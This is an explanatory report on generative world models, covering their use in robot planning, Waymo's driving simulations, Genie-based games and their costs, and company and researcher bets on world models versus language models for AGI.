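A robot can also use a world model while it works. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes Meta's test of this approach with a model that predicts summaries of future scenes rather than their pixels. The team trained the model on internet video, then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from the DROID dataset. These recordings showed how the arm moved but had no labels for the task or whether it succeeded.

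The robot compared the predicted results of many possible movements with a picture of the goal, and planned again after each movement. For longer tasks, people also supplied pictures of the stages in between, such as the gripper holding a cup. Without them, the model would have had to predict much further ahead, with larger errors.

The team tested this in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. On average, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that copies human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Both systems could reliably move the arm to a chosen position, so they differed mainly in how well they handled the objects.

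Planning was clearly better in this comparison, but Octo is a weaker baseline than π0.5 or the Gemini policies. The percentages are also rough because there were only 20 attempts at each task. With 16 successes out of 20, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Meta also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. With Cosmos, the robot never completed the pick-and-place tasks. This supports Yann LeCun's argument that an agent's internal model shouldn't have to generate every pixel. But even at 16 seconds per movement, a task with 20 movements would take more than five minutes, while a policy that has learned to copy demonstrations can react almost at once.

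The lack of touch limits this method as well. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the planner depends on what its representation captures. A picture of a cup in the right place doesn't show how hard to hold it, so the method is better suited to moving a cup than to screwing on a lid.

### Turning a video model into a policy

The fourth use combines the world model and the policy in a single model. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a version of Nvidia's video generator that outputs the robot's next movements together with the camera images that should follow and an estimate of how well the attempt will go. The robot can carry out the movements directly, or it can generate several options and choose the one with the best predicted outcome, which takes more computing.

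A video generator has already learned something about how objects move, so it should need fewer demonstrations to learn how to move them with a robot. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Cosmos Policy succeeded 67.1% of the time after 50 demonstrations per task. An earlier system, Video Policy, needed 300 per task to reach 66.0%. If a demonstration takes two minutes, that saves an operator more than eight hours per task.

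Video Policy also started from a video generator, so this result doesn't show that video models beat other kinds of policy. The team's trials with a real two-armed robot are more relevant, because they compared Cosmos Policy with vision-language-action models trained on the same demonstrations. Cosmos Policy had the highest average score. Its world model still learned from human demonstrations, and the team tested it partly in a hand-written simulator, so it complements demonstrations and simulators more than it replaces them.

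Demonstrations alone were not enough for good planning. People mostly demonstrate how to do a task correctly, so the training data contained few mistakes. After the team trained the model on the robot's own attempts, it predicted the results of movements more accurately and made better plans. The robot therefore has to fail at some real tasks before its world model can predict similar failures.

DreamZero, which Nvidia researchers presented in February 2026, also predicts video and movements together. In trials with real robots, it did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new surroundings. Learning from only 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks by more than 40%. Recording a person doing a job is much easier than steering a robot through it, as ordinary demonstrations require.

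Controlling a robot with a video model takes more computing power than copying demonstrations. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, and its designers had to speed it up considerably before it could choose movements seven times a second. The Gemini policy in the Veo study runs on a single graphics processor and outputs 50 movements for each second of action. For a robot that repeats one familiar job in a factory, copying demonstrations is probably still the more economical choice. Video models look most useful for robots that must handle new jobs and places.

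### Waymo's simulated roads

Self-driving cars are the most advanced practical use of Genie so far. In February 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced a world model built on Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). It generates what a car's cameras would record and what its lidar, which uses laser pulses to find the distance to surrounding objects, would measure. Genie 3 had learned only from ordinary video, so Waymo trained it further to produce the lidar data.

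Waymo's engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and other traffic, or describing a scene in words. For example, they can replay a real journey in which the car gave way at a junction and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Waymo reports that older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recordings, break down when the new route is too far from the original one. Waymo's world model can fill in the parts of the scene that the cameras did not record.

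World models can also simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to record in large numbers. Examples include a tornado, a lorry facing the wrong way across a road, and an elephant. Waymo's cars may never have encountered an elephant, but Genie 3's training videos probably contained many. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar.

Driving suits video models better than handling objects does. A car mainly has to avoid touching things, and cameras and lidar can measure where they are and how fast they are moving, whereas a robot hand has to touch things to do its job. But it is difficult to check whether simulations of the rarest events are realistic. Waymo can compare simulated rain with recordings of rain, but it may have no lidar recording of a tornado to compare with the generated one.

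Waymo uses these simulations to prepare its driving software and test its safety. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the simulations to help it expand to more markets. But Waymo published no measurement of their effect on safety. It said its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but it had used simulation long before Genie 3, so the cars' safety record can't show how much the new model contributes.

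Measuring directly whether training with the world model reduces serious crashes would be very hard. Suppose cars have one serious crash per million miles, and the training reduces that rate by 10%. To detect the difference reliably, Waymo would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles with each version of its software. When it introduced the model, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles in total without a human driver. A more practical test would be to simulate real near-misses that the world model had not seen in training, starting a few seconds before each one, and check whether its predictions matched what happened.

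### Genie 4 and the robot that wasn't there

Google DeepMind has also begun trying Genie 4 in robotics. In Hadsell and colleagues' example, Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models, writes a detailed plan for a robot's task. Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene, and the video shows a robot carrying them out. Google describes this as an "infinite playground for robotics simulations".

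In this example, Argon supplied words and Genie 4 drew a robot doing what they described, with no robot policy involved. A real robot needs precise motor commands, and the hardest part of a task such as picking up a wet cup may be a movement that a caption describes in three words. The captions can also make success look easier than it is. For example, the generated laboratory arm might fill a well despite bad aim. In the Veo study, by contrast, the video model received the arm's positions and had to predict whether they would work.

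Google did not report a success rate for the Genie 4 example or a trial of the plan on a real robot. It also did not establish whether a policy could practise in the scene and then do the task better. The experiment shows that Argon and Genie 4 can produce a coherent video of a robot at work. Engineers might use such videos to think of situations to test, but they can't yet rely on them to predict what a robot will do.

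Two weeks earlier, Google had shown a different way of using Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a task in which Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, had to pick up drink cans and put them in a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a hand-written physics simulator, and practised balancing on three legs there. The real robot then stepped on the pedal and dropped a can inside.

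Rao gives no success rate for this task either, but a real robot did complete it. The simulator could also calculate the forces that keep Spot upright, which video does not show. Argon can build such simulations from camera images, videos of people or sketches on paper. If it can do so reliably, it will remove much of the labour that has made physics simulators expensive. That would support OpenAI's side of the argument, because a general-purpose model that writes good code could then create practice worlds for robots without generating video. Cloth, liquids and crowded rooms would still be difficult to simulate, and a video model might remain better for them.

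Argon can also direct robots inside Gemini Omni, Google's video model. In one demonstration, it guided a pair of generated robot hands through 33 steps to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word "Argon". The instructions require Argon to state which parts of the table become empty whenever an object moves, presumably because the video model might otherwise leave a copy of the tile behind. This can't happen in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which stores one position for each object.

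## Use of generated worlds in games

In games, generated worlds have so far been useful mainly for trying out ideas before a studio builds anything. Google, Microsoft and the video-generation company Runway have made playable worlds, but they describe these as research, and none names a commercial game that runs on its model. The obstacles to a finished game are unreliable rules, short memory and cost.

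### What people can play

Google opened Project Genie on 29 January 2026 to adults in the United States who subscribe to its AI Ultra plan. As Rivas and colleagues describe it, a player types a description or uploads an image, adjusts a preview of the opening scene, and chooses a first-person or third-person view. The player can then walk, ride, fly or drive through the world for up to 60 seconds and download a video of the trip. Players can also make new versions of existing worlds. Google warned that characters could be hard to control or slow to respond. It also excluded business accounts, so studios could hardly use the app at that stage.

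overfeed.news reports that the app now includes Genie 4 and an agent that helps people design worlds through conversation. On 19 November, Google also began letting software developers build the model into their own products (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that sessions in the developer version have a hard limit of 120 seconds and cannot be re-entered once they end. Google advises developers that scenes are most coherent in the first 45 to 90 seconds. This may be why sources give both one-minute and two-minute figures for Genie 4.

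The start-ups Decart and Etched developed Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that loses track of the player's surroundings. It runs at 20 frames a second and lets players jump and pick up objects, according to The Decoder.

Microsoft's Muse models learned from commercial games. The first learned from seven years' worth of play in Bleeding Edge, a multiplayer combat game from one of Microsoft's studios, and generated about one image a second. Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments* presents a faster version that anyone could try online. It learned from a week of play that professional game testers recorded in part of one level of the shooting game Quake II, and it generates just over 10 frames a second. Players can run, crouch, shoot, blow up barrels and even find some of the level's secret areas. If they reach the lift at the end, the picture freezes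 because the recordings stopped there. This method can't replace the work of designing a game, because the model needs an existing game to learn from.

Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes the most flexible controls of the four. The player moves the camera and sends written actions to a character or the scene, such as a sword slash or a dust storm. Typing is too slow for live play, so the demonstration links keys to prepared sentences. Pressing W, for example, might send "The character moves forward". Sessions have no preset length, though Runway gives no figure for how long a world stays consistent. GWM Worlds 2 is a research preview, and access requires contacting the company.

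Jack Parker-Holder, who co-led work on Genie 3, told a16z speedrun in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that Genie began in 2022 because the team lacked environments varied enough for training general agents. The first Genie turned out to be fun to play as well. Asked in August 2025 whether entertainment, education or agent training would reach a large scale first, he said it was hard to predict.

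### What these worlds lack as games

Players of a 40-hour adventure game expect to find the same sword in the same bag when they return two days later. A game engine saves the bag's contents to a file. A developer using Genie 4 could save the last picture of one session and start the next from it, but the picture wouldn't show what was in the bag. GWM Worlds 2 can continue from a video, and in one example it kept the surroundings and sound consistent with an eight-second clip, but it would still have no record of anything the clip didn't show.

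GWM Worlds 2 permanently keeps the opening picture and a written description of the world in memory, but older frames and actions drop out as new ones arrive. Suppose the description includes a locked door and the player unlocks it. The record of the unlocking eventually drops out, but the door is still locked in the description, so it may become locked again in the game.

It is also difficult to enforce exact rules in a generated world. In the Quake II model, fights can deal the wrong damage and the health counter is unreliable. The model uses only the last 0.9 seconds of play, so a player can make an enemy disappear, or a new one appear, by looking at the floor for a second. Microsoft's researchers point out that this can be fun. In a competition it would be cheating, and a rule to prevent it would require a separate record of where the enemies were.

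Runway lets designers write "laws" for a world in ordinary language, such as how gravity works and what a character can do. The model learned to follow such descriptions from examples, so these laws are less reliable than rules written in code, which run every time. For example, a monster may die on the second hit even if the designer wrote that it dies on the third.

A generated world with several players also has to keep everyone's version of events consistent. Conventional games usually do this by keeping one record on a server and drawing a separate view of it for each player. Runway's demonstration gives each person a role, such as player 1, player 2 or a director who controls the weather, and keeps events consistent by broadcasting the same video and sound to all of them. This would suit friends sharing a quest, but not a game like hide-and-seek, where the seeker mustn't see what the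 hider sees. Separate views would require generated videos that always agreed with each other, and Google still lists shared environments with several users among Genie 4's unsolved problems.

Delay matters too, especially in fast games. 凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 responds to a key press in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a good connection. A character running at 5 metres a second would travel between 1 and 2.5 metres before the player's next command took effect. That delay is tolerable when walking through a city but too long for jumping between rooftops. Google serves Genie 4 only from data centres in the United States, and the controls stutter noticeably when a signal's round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds, so distant players would be at a disadvantage.

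A designer also needs to decide what players will find. Runway gets better results when someone writes all the actions in advance, because the text can describe what will come into view as the camera turns. In live play the model has to generate those details without a description, which is a problem if the plot depends on a clue on the back wall. Microsoft has a partial remedy, which is to paste a picture of an object into the recent frames. When its researchers did this with a power cell in a Muse world based on the game Bleeding Edge, the object stayed in the scene for the player to interact with.

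Some kinds of game demand much less of generated video. Runway suggests visual novels and interactive films, in which the video can pause until the player makes a decision. A short delay would do no harm in these games, and a simple program could keep track of the plot. If any finished game built on generated video succeeds, the first will probably be of this kind rather than a shooter.

### Combining generated worlds with engines

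Runway acknowledges that full use of its model can require separate software that tracks the state of the world and writes actions as the game goes on, including character dialogue. This software would do much of what a game engine does now. The Code World Model project divides the work in a similar way, with a program that stores the state and a video model that draws it. In both cases, generated video would replace the graphics, but a person or a coding agent would still have to write the game.

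Another approach is to generate the scenery once and then use it in an ordinary game engine. World Labs' Marble and Tencent's Hunyuan World Model 1.0 produce three-dimensional scenes instead of live video. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* notes that developers can refine exported scenes and reuse them in other projects, while live video is better suited to training agents. An exported castle has the same number of towers every time the player looks at it, and the engine can apply its usual rules to the walls.

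张俊波, the chief executive of Unity China, doubts that a single sentence will ever produce a complete game, 刘晓洁 (2026) reports in *谷歌Genie 4来了，“一句话生成世界”更近了*, an article on Genie 4 and game development. A game also needs rules, balanced numbers and years of updates. 张俊波 expects AI to transform production lines that now rely on dozens of specialist jobs, and the engine to bring together models, artwork, code and publishing. Unity sells an engine, so this forecast suits its business, but it also fits what current models can and can't do.

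### The cost of an hour of play

Google charges developers $17.50 per million tokens of Genie 4's video and sound, and each frame uses 240 tokens, 凤凰网 reports. At 24 frames a second, an hour of play costs

240 × 24 × 3,600 × $17.50 / 1,000,000 ≈ $363.

This comes to about $6.05 a minute, so the $70 that a big new game might cost would buy less than 12 minutes. The hour would also be split into at least 30 sessions.

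For comparison, if a $1,500 gaming computer provides 3,000 hours of play, it costs 50 cents an hour. If it uses 400 watts and electricity costs 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, power adds 7 cents an hour. Genie 4 is more than 600 times as expensive, not counting the game itself. If its price fell tenfold every year, which is only an assumption, it would take nearly three years to reach 57 cents an hour.

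Google's price may be far above its own costs. The company has said that each session in the original Project Genie used a dedicated chip, but there is no published figure for Genie 4. If Genie 4 also uses one chip, and that chip rents for $10 an hour, the computing would cost $10 per player-hour, about 18 times as much as the home computer. Using more chips would add to that cost, as would running the Gemini models that guide the scene.

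| Way of playing | Cost of one hour | Cost of 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 at Google's developer price | $363 | $18,144 |
| One rented chip at $10 an hour (assumed) | $10 | $500 |
| Conventional game on the player's own computer (assumed) | $0.57 | $28 |

Using Genie 4 would also shift the cost of running a game from the player to the publisher. A conventional offline game runs on the player's own machine, so another 50 hours of play costs the publisher nothing. With Genie 4, the publisher would pay for every minute of play and, unless it charged by the hour, would lose the most money on the customers who played the most.

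Google's limits on developers would prevent a large release anyway. Even the highest tier that 凤凰网 lists allows ten sessions at once and 1,000 requests a day. If each session counts as one request, a developer's customers could play for a combined total of about 33 hours a day.

### Prototypes and planned shots

The same price looks reasonable for a studio that only wants to experiment. Thirty worlds of two minutes each would cost about $363, or $12 per world, while one programmer might cost the studio $500 a day (an assumed figure).

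Google's early testers have been using Genie 4 to try out ideas for games and films. Game developers turn a rough idea into a place they can explore, and test its visual style, materials and ways of interacting before they write any engine code, 刘晓洁 reports. Film-makers step into a scene and try different camera positions, lighting and dialogue as part of pre-visualisation, which means planning shots before the expensive filming starts. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) lists pre-visualisation and early game prototyping among the professional uses that Google has in mind.

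Errors matter less when the generated world is only a draft. Popular AI notes that a film-maker exploring a shot might cope with an extra castle tower. The lack of a save file hardly matters either, because the studio will discard the generated version.

A generated prototype can show whether flying over a flooded city looks exciting, but not whether a fight is too difficult, because the damage may not be the same each time. The accounts of how testers use Genie 4 come from Google, and they don't measure how much time a studio saved or whether its finished game was better.

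### Investors and developers

Shares in video game companies fell on 30 January, the day after Project Genie's release. Peters reports in *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool* that Take-Two, which publishes *Grand Theft Auto*, closed down 7.9% and Roblox, an online platform for user-made games, lost 13.2%. Unity fell the most, by 24.2%. Kachwala (2026), in *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model*, linked the falls to the possibility that such models could disrupt how studios make games.

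Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* reports that Nintendo and CD Projekt also fell. It puts Unity's largest loss during the day at 35%, but the prices it quotes show a fall from $38.40 to $27.80, which is 28%. Analyst Dylan Becker called the fears "overblown". In PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*, Andrew Green, chief executive of Storygrounds, said the reaction showed "how little Wall Street understands games".

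The falls in share prices are evidence of what investors feared, and they came long before anyone could have built a game on the technology. Project Genie offered a minute of exploration and did not save progress. Unity's large fall is especially odd if generated scenery ends up inside game engines, because Unity could then benefit from it.

Many people who make games are also hostile to generative AI for other reasons. The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 people in the industry for its 2026 report, and 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Only 7% called the effect positive. Visual and technical artists were the most negative, at 64%, followed by designers and writers at 63%. One developer would rather "quit the industry than use generative AI", TechSpot reports.

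The survey covered generative AI in general, so it doesn't measure opinions of Genie. Fear of job loss may explain some of the hostility, since 28% of respondents had lost a job in the previous two years. Despite the hostility, 36% of respondents used generative AI at work. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support teams and marketing firms.

The survey respondents' uses of generative AI are closer to the experience of Genie 4's testers. Research and brainstorming were the most common, at 81%, while 35% used it for prototyping. Only 5% used it for features that players encounter, according to software vendor Ziva's analysis of the survey. Better world models might raise that figure, but the artists and designers who would have to use them are the most opposed to generative AI.

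## What laboratories fund and what experts expect

In 2026 OpenAI moved away from generated video, first as a product and then as its preferred route to robots. Google DeepMind continues to develop both Genie and Gemini, and AMD and Amazon have agreed to spend billions of dollars on two start-ups known for world models. These decisions show what people with inside knowledge think is worth funding, but they are weaker evidence than experiments because companies also have to consider costs, rivals and what they can sell.

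### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI once described Sora as much more than a way to make entertaining clips. Its announcement of the second version, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), calls world-simulation systems "critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". The model came with an app that let people put themselves into short videos, and OpenAI hoped to build a social network around the app.

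OpenAI's Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. In March OpenAI told its staff that it would close the app, the website and the service for software developers. Sora used a lot of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. The closure ended a planned deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The research team stayed to work on simulating the world for robotics.

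Greg Brockman explained OpenAI's choice to concentrate on text models to Kantrowitz mostly by a shortage of computing power. He said the company didn't have enough even for the two products at the top of its list, and that it was very hard to keep developing two separate families of models. He called the choice a matter of "sequencing and timing" rather than of the families' relative importance. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something because of this focus, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", and said that a company in this field has to make a bet.

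That is a much more cautious position than his claim that GPT models will lead to AGI. His evidence for that claim also concerned computer work. An OpenAI model took 12 hours to solve a problem that a physicist had been stuck on for some time. This is a reason to expect rapid progress in science that people can do on a computer, but it has little to do with whether the same model could learn to load a dishwasher.

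"Text models" is also a slightly misleading name for what OpenAI kept, because Brockman said the company would continue to invest in image generation. He explained that its image generator uses the GPT architecture, whereas Sora belongs to what he called the world-model and diffusion branch. His argument for closing Sora doesn't depend on video models failing, since he also listed world models, along with coding and scientific discovery, among the areas where deep learning can discover the rules behind the data.

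A laboratory might close a project that works because another use of the money returns more. Suppose it has $100 million to spend on computing, and each dollar returns $3 if spent on language models and $2 if spent on video. It should spend everything on language models, even though video would also be profitable. A laboratory with $200 million might run out of good uses for language models after $120 million and spend the other $80 million on video. The two laboratories could make these different choices while agreeing completely about what video models can do.

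Downloads had fallen, so OpenAI may also have closed the app because it was losing its audience. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, so although the closure is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities in March, it is weak evidence about what AGI requires.

### From Sora to Astra

OpenAI has since changed course, and its later decision is more informative because it concerned the best technical route to robots. At the start of 2026, its researchers assumed that they should build on models such as Sora. In November, the company confirmed that it had broken up its separate robotics team (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). It said it did this because it had found that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be used directly to control robots.

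Astra came out on 3 September. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the painting as astonishingly good after five rounds. A single demonstration chosen by an employee is weak evidence, but Astra also did well on a benchmark, Nvidia's RoboLab-120. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), an article on the end of the robotics team, reports that Astra scored 74.8% with the software around OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 66.3% when it generated its output directly, compared with 51% for a specialised robot policy.

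The reorganisation came less than six months after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced OpenAI Robotics with 19 job openings. The company had reserved a booth at CoRL, a leading conference on robot learning, but Shao found it empty. OpenAI says it is speeding up its work on robots, not abandoning it. The researchers now report to the head of the main research team, and Altman still hopes to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

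In March, OpenAI had accepted that generated worlds would help with robots, even if they might not lead to AGI. The November decision casts doubt on their use for robots too. Guanya Shi, who works on robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably now regards robotics as "no longer a special problem" but as one more application of general intelligence, like legal or financial work. If that view is right, improving robots depends on improving the general model.

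This conclusion warrants caution. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027, so it has a motive to cut teams and describe the cuts as progress. It has not published how it trained Astra, so outsiders can't rule out that video models supplied some of the training data. People in the robotics industry told 宋 that GPT models cannot replace models designed for robots.

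Other companies have kept spending on specialised robot models. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, plans to train its models on up to 100,000 graphics processors, and its competitor NEURA has announced up to $1.4 billion in financing. Some of these plans may predate Astra, so they don't show what the companies think of it.

OpenAI has made this kind of decision before. It closed its first robotics team in 2020, a year after its robot hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said that robot data was scarce and that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. The company focused on language models instead, and six years later a successor to those models can control a robot arm.

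That is probably the best real example of the critical-path argument. OpenAI put robots aside, improved its general models, and came back to robots with a much stronger tool. But it is only one case, and OpenAI also benefited from work done elsewhere. Other companies kept building robots, and Nvidia built the test on which Astra did so well. If every laboratory had dropped robotics in 2020, Astra would have had much less to work with.

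The company may also reverse its March decision to close Sora. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring the model back, after xAI and Google had continued with their own video models. A revival would fit Brockman's phrase about sequencing and timing. It would restore the earlier plan for robots only if OpenAI also returned to using video models to train them.

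### Why Google DeepMind pays for both

Google DeepMind develops both Gemini and its world model, Genie. Genie 4 uses Gemini models to plan and monitor its scenes.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks that larger language models will not be enough for AGI and that further breakthroughs are needed, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*. In a December 2025 conversation with Hannah Fry on the company's podcast, he explained why he counts world models among those breakthroughs. He said language models had learned more about the world than he expected, because language holds more information than people thought. But he said much of what people know about space, movement and how physical things work is hard to put into words, and some of it has to come from experience. He wants robots to have that knowledge, along with an assistant that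 could help people in their daily lives.

This is close to Yann LeCun's argument about how little text conveys, but Hassabis does not treat language models as a dead end. He expects AGI to need both larger models and new ideas, and said Google DeepMind divides its effort about equally between them.

His reasons apply mainly to AGI that can do all work. They are also better arguments for learning from video and experience in general than for any particular product. Kantrowitz told Brockman that Hassabis had found Nano Banana, Google's image model, particularly close to AGI. But Nano Banana belongs to the Gemini family, so it is more like the image generator that OpenAI kept than like Sora.

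Google's spending on both is weaker evidence than it appears. The company has large advertising profits and designs its own AI chips, so it resembles the richer laboratory in the example above. Genie can also justify its cost without leading to AGI, through subscriptions, developers' fees and Waymo's simulations. Google does not publish what it spends on Genie, so outsiders can't compare that with its spending on Gemini.

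### What AMD and Amazon are buying

On 28 September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion in AMD shares (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). World Labs had previously raised about $1 billion. AMD said it expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approved. Li is to become AMD's chief scientist.

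Li founded World Labs because she believed that the universe consists of things, not words, so "language alone isn't sufficient for model development". She sold it for more practical reasons. The company had spent a year adapting its models to AMD's chips, and she argues that AI will stay inefficient and "trapped in the digital world" without a focused effort on hardware.

AMD's own reasons are that it wants to design chips for robots and self-driving cars and to compete with Nvidia, which also makes world models. A chipmaker gains if many customers train and run video models, whether or not those models bring AGI closer.

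A high price also doesn't mean the buyer expects success. Suppose AMD thought World Labs had a 10% chance of becoming worth $82 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing. The company would then be worth $8.2 billion on average, even though AMD thought it had a 90% chance of failing.

Amazon's large deal with Decart, one of the two start-ups behind the Minecraft imitation Oasis, may be only partly a bet on generated worlds. The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026) described the company's two main products: Lucy, which edits live video, and Oasis, which Decart now offers for testing robots and self-driving cars. Investors had valued Decart at nearly $4 billion in May.

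The talks became an agreement on 23 November, but Amazon is reportedly not buying those models. According to Dina (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*, it is paying about $7.5 billion for software that makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on different chips, and for the team that wrote it. Amazon wants the software partly for its own Trainium chips. It has not confirmed the price, and regulators still have to approve the deal.

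Amazon is paying nearly twice Decart's May valuation in a deal that excludes the products that made the company known. Much of the price seems intended to retain people, since the three founders could receive $4.8 billion of it, or 64%, in shares that depend on meeting targets over five years. Decart may have become good at writing very fast software because generating a world in real time requires it. If so, research on generated worlds has helped AI in general, though not in the way Google DeepMind describes.

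Anthropic considered buying Decart for up to $6 billion in September but walked away after examining the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon In Talks To Buy Israeli AI Startup Decart*. That decision doesn't establish Anthropic's opinion of world models, because Decart's software could also have made its Claude models cheaper to run, and a buyer can drop a deal over the price, the contracts or the accounts. Anthropic's focus on language models and coding suggests priorities like OpenAI's, but that is also an inference, based on what it sells.

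LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is more focused on world models. It launched in March 2026 with about $1 billion from investors to develop internal world models rather than ones like Genie. But its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned against taking the label too seriously, predicting to TechCrunch that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds.

### What other researchers think is missing

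Many prominent researchers disagree with Brockman, but they don't all favor the same alternative to larger language models. The Decoder collected several of their views after his interview.

| Researcher | What they think AI needs | Their stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan at several levels | Founded AMI Labs |
| François Chollet | The ability to learn new skills efficiently and form its own abstractions | Created the ARC-AGI tests, which try to measure this |
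| David Silver | Learning from its own experience, not from human knowledge | Founded a start-up that works on learning in simulation |
| Jerry Tworek | Practice in simulations of human work | Founded Core Automation to build them |

Of the four, only LeCun makes the physical world central to the objection. Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, wants simulated workplaces. For most office jobs, these could be ordinary software and text, like the simulated computers that Alibaba's Qwen team used. The argument Silver made with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton would apply to agents that learn from real experiments as well as those that learn in simulators.

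Chollet objected that language models have to learn everything from scratch outside the subjects they trained on, and he rated their intelligence "very low." The November scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games have weakened that objection. The top-scoring models may still learn less efficiently than people in other settings, but Chollet's rating is now hard to defend for the best models.

Researchers at the same company disagree as well. Adam Brown, who works at Google DeepMind, has defended the current design of language models. He compares predicting the next token with biological evolution, in which a simple rule applied at an enormous scale produced great complexity. The comparison explains why a simple training objective need not produce a simple mind, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction will produce everything AGI needs. Evolution, unlike next-token prediction, also acted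 on organisms living in the physical world.

Nearly everyone in this debate stands to gain from a particular answer. LeCun, Silver and Tworek have companies to finance, and Hassabis and Brockman have products to promote. They may still be right, and some of them chose their companies because of what they already believed. LeCun, for example, argued against language models for years before he left Meta. A better reason for caution is that people who have spent their careers on one approach know its successes in detail and those of other approaches mainly by reputation. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Brockman's admission that OpenAI could be missing something, or Hassabis's admission that language models learned more than he expected.

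Two researchers without a world-model company to promote question the terms of the debate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, points out that world models have long been common in the field. A chess program has one in the rules that determine which position follows each move, and a route planner has one in its map. In his view, the start-ups can't claim to have discovered a missing ingredient. Learning such models from video is new, and it needs its own justification.

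Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human thinking at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that "world model" is well defined. If she is right, counting experts for and against world models would be of little use, because they might mean different things by the term.

### What surveys have asked

In the survey cited most often in this debate, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, but the survey did not ask about world models. The results appeared in a March 2025 report by a panel on the future of AI research, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

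The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in universities and 53% were in North America. They chose to take part, so the 76% could be off by more than the roughly four percentage points expected from a random sample of that many AI researchers. People at the companies that train the largest models, who know most about what scaling achieves, were in the minority. University researchers also have a reason to hope that progress depends on new ideas, since they can't afford the largest training runs.

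The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. "Current AI approaches" could mean language models that learn only from text, or it could include images, video and reinforcement learning. A respondent might have expected scaling to fail because AI needs better memory, logical reasoning or robots, without believing that it needs generated worlds. Someone at Google DeepMind could even have counted Genie, then in its second version, among the current approaches.

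The answers also came before the coding agents and mathematical results of 2026, and before Astra controlled a robot. The survey is good evidence that most of its respondents were sceptical about scaling at the time. It doesn't show how many have since changed their minds, or that they thought world models were the solution.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation could be fully automated, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

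The two answers are 69 years apart, though they should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps people who think of tasks picture things that computers already do fairly well, while people who think of occupations picture nurses and plumbers. Neither question separates computer work from physical work, the distinction that matters most for generated worlds.

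A more useful survey would define a generative world model and ask each person to estimate the chance of AGI for computer work by 2035 if research on such models continued, and the chance if it stopped today. It would repeat both questions for AGI for all work. Someone who answered 60% and 58% would think these models almost irrelevant, while someone who answered 60% and 20% would think them close to necessary. Both people would give the same 60% chance in an ordinary survey about when AGI will arrive.
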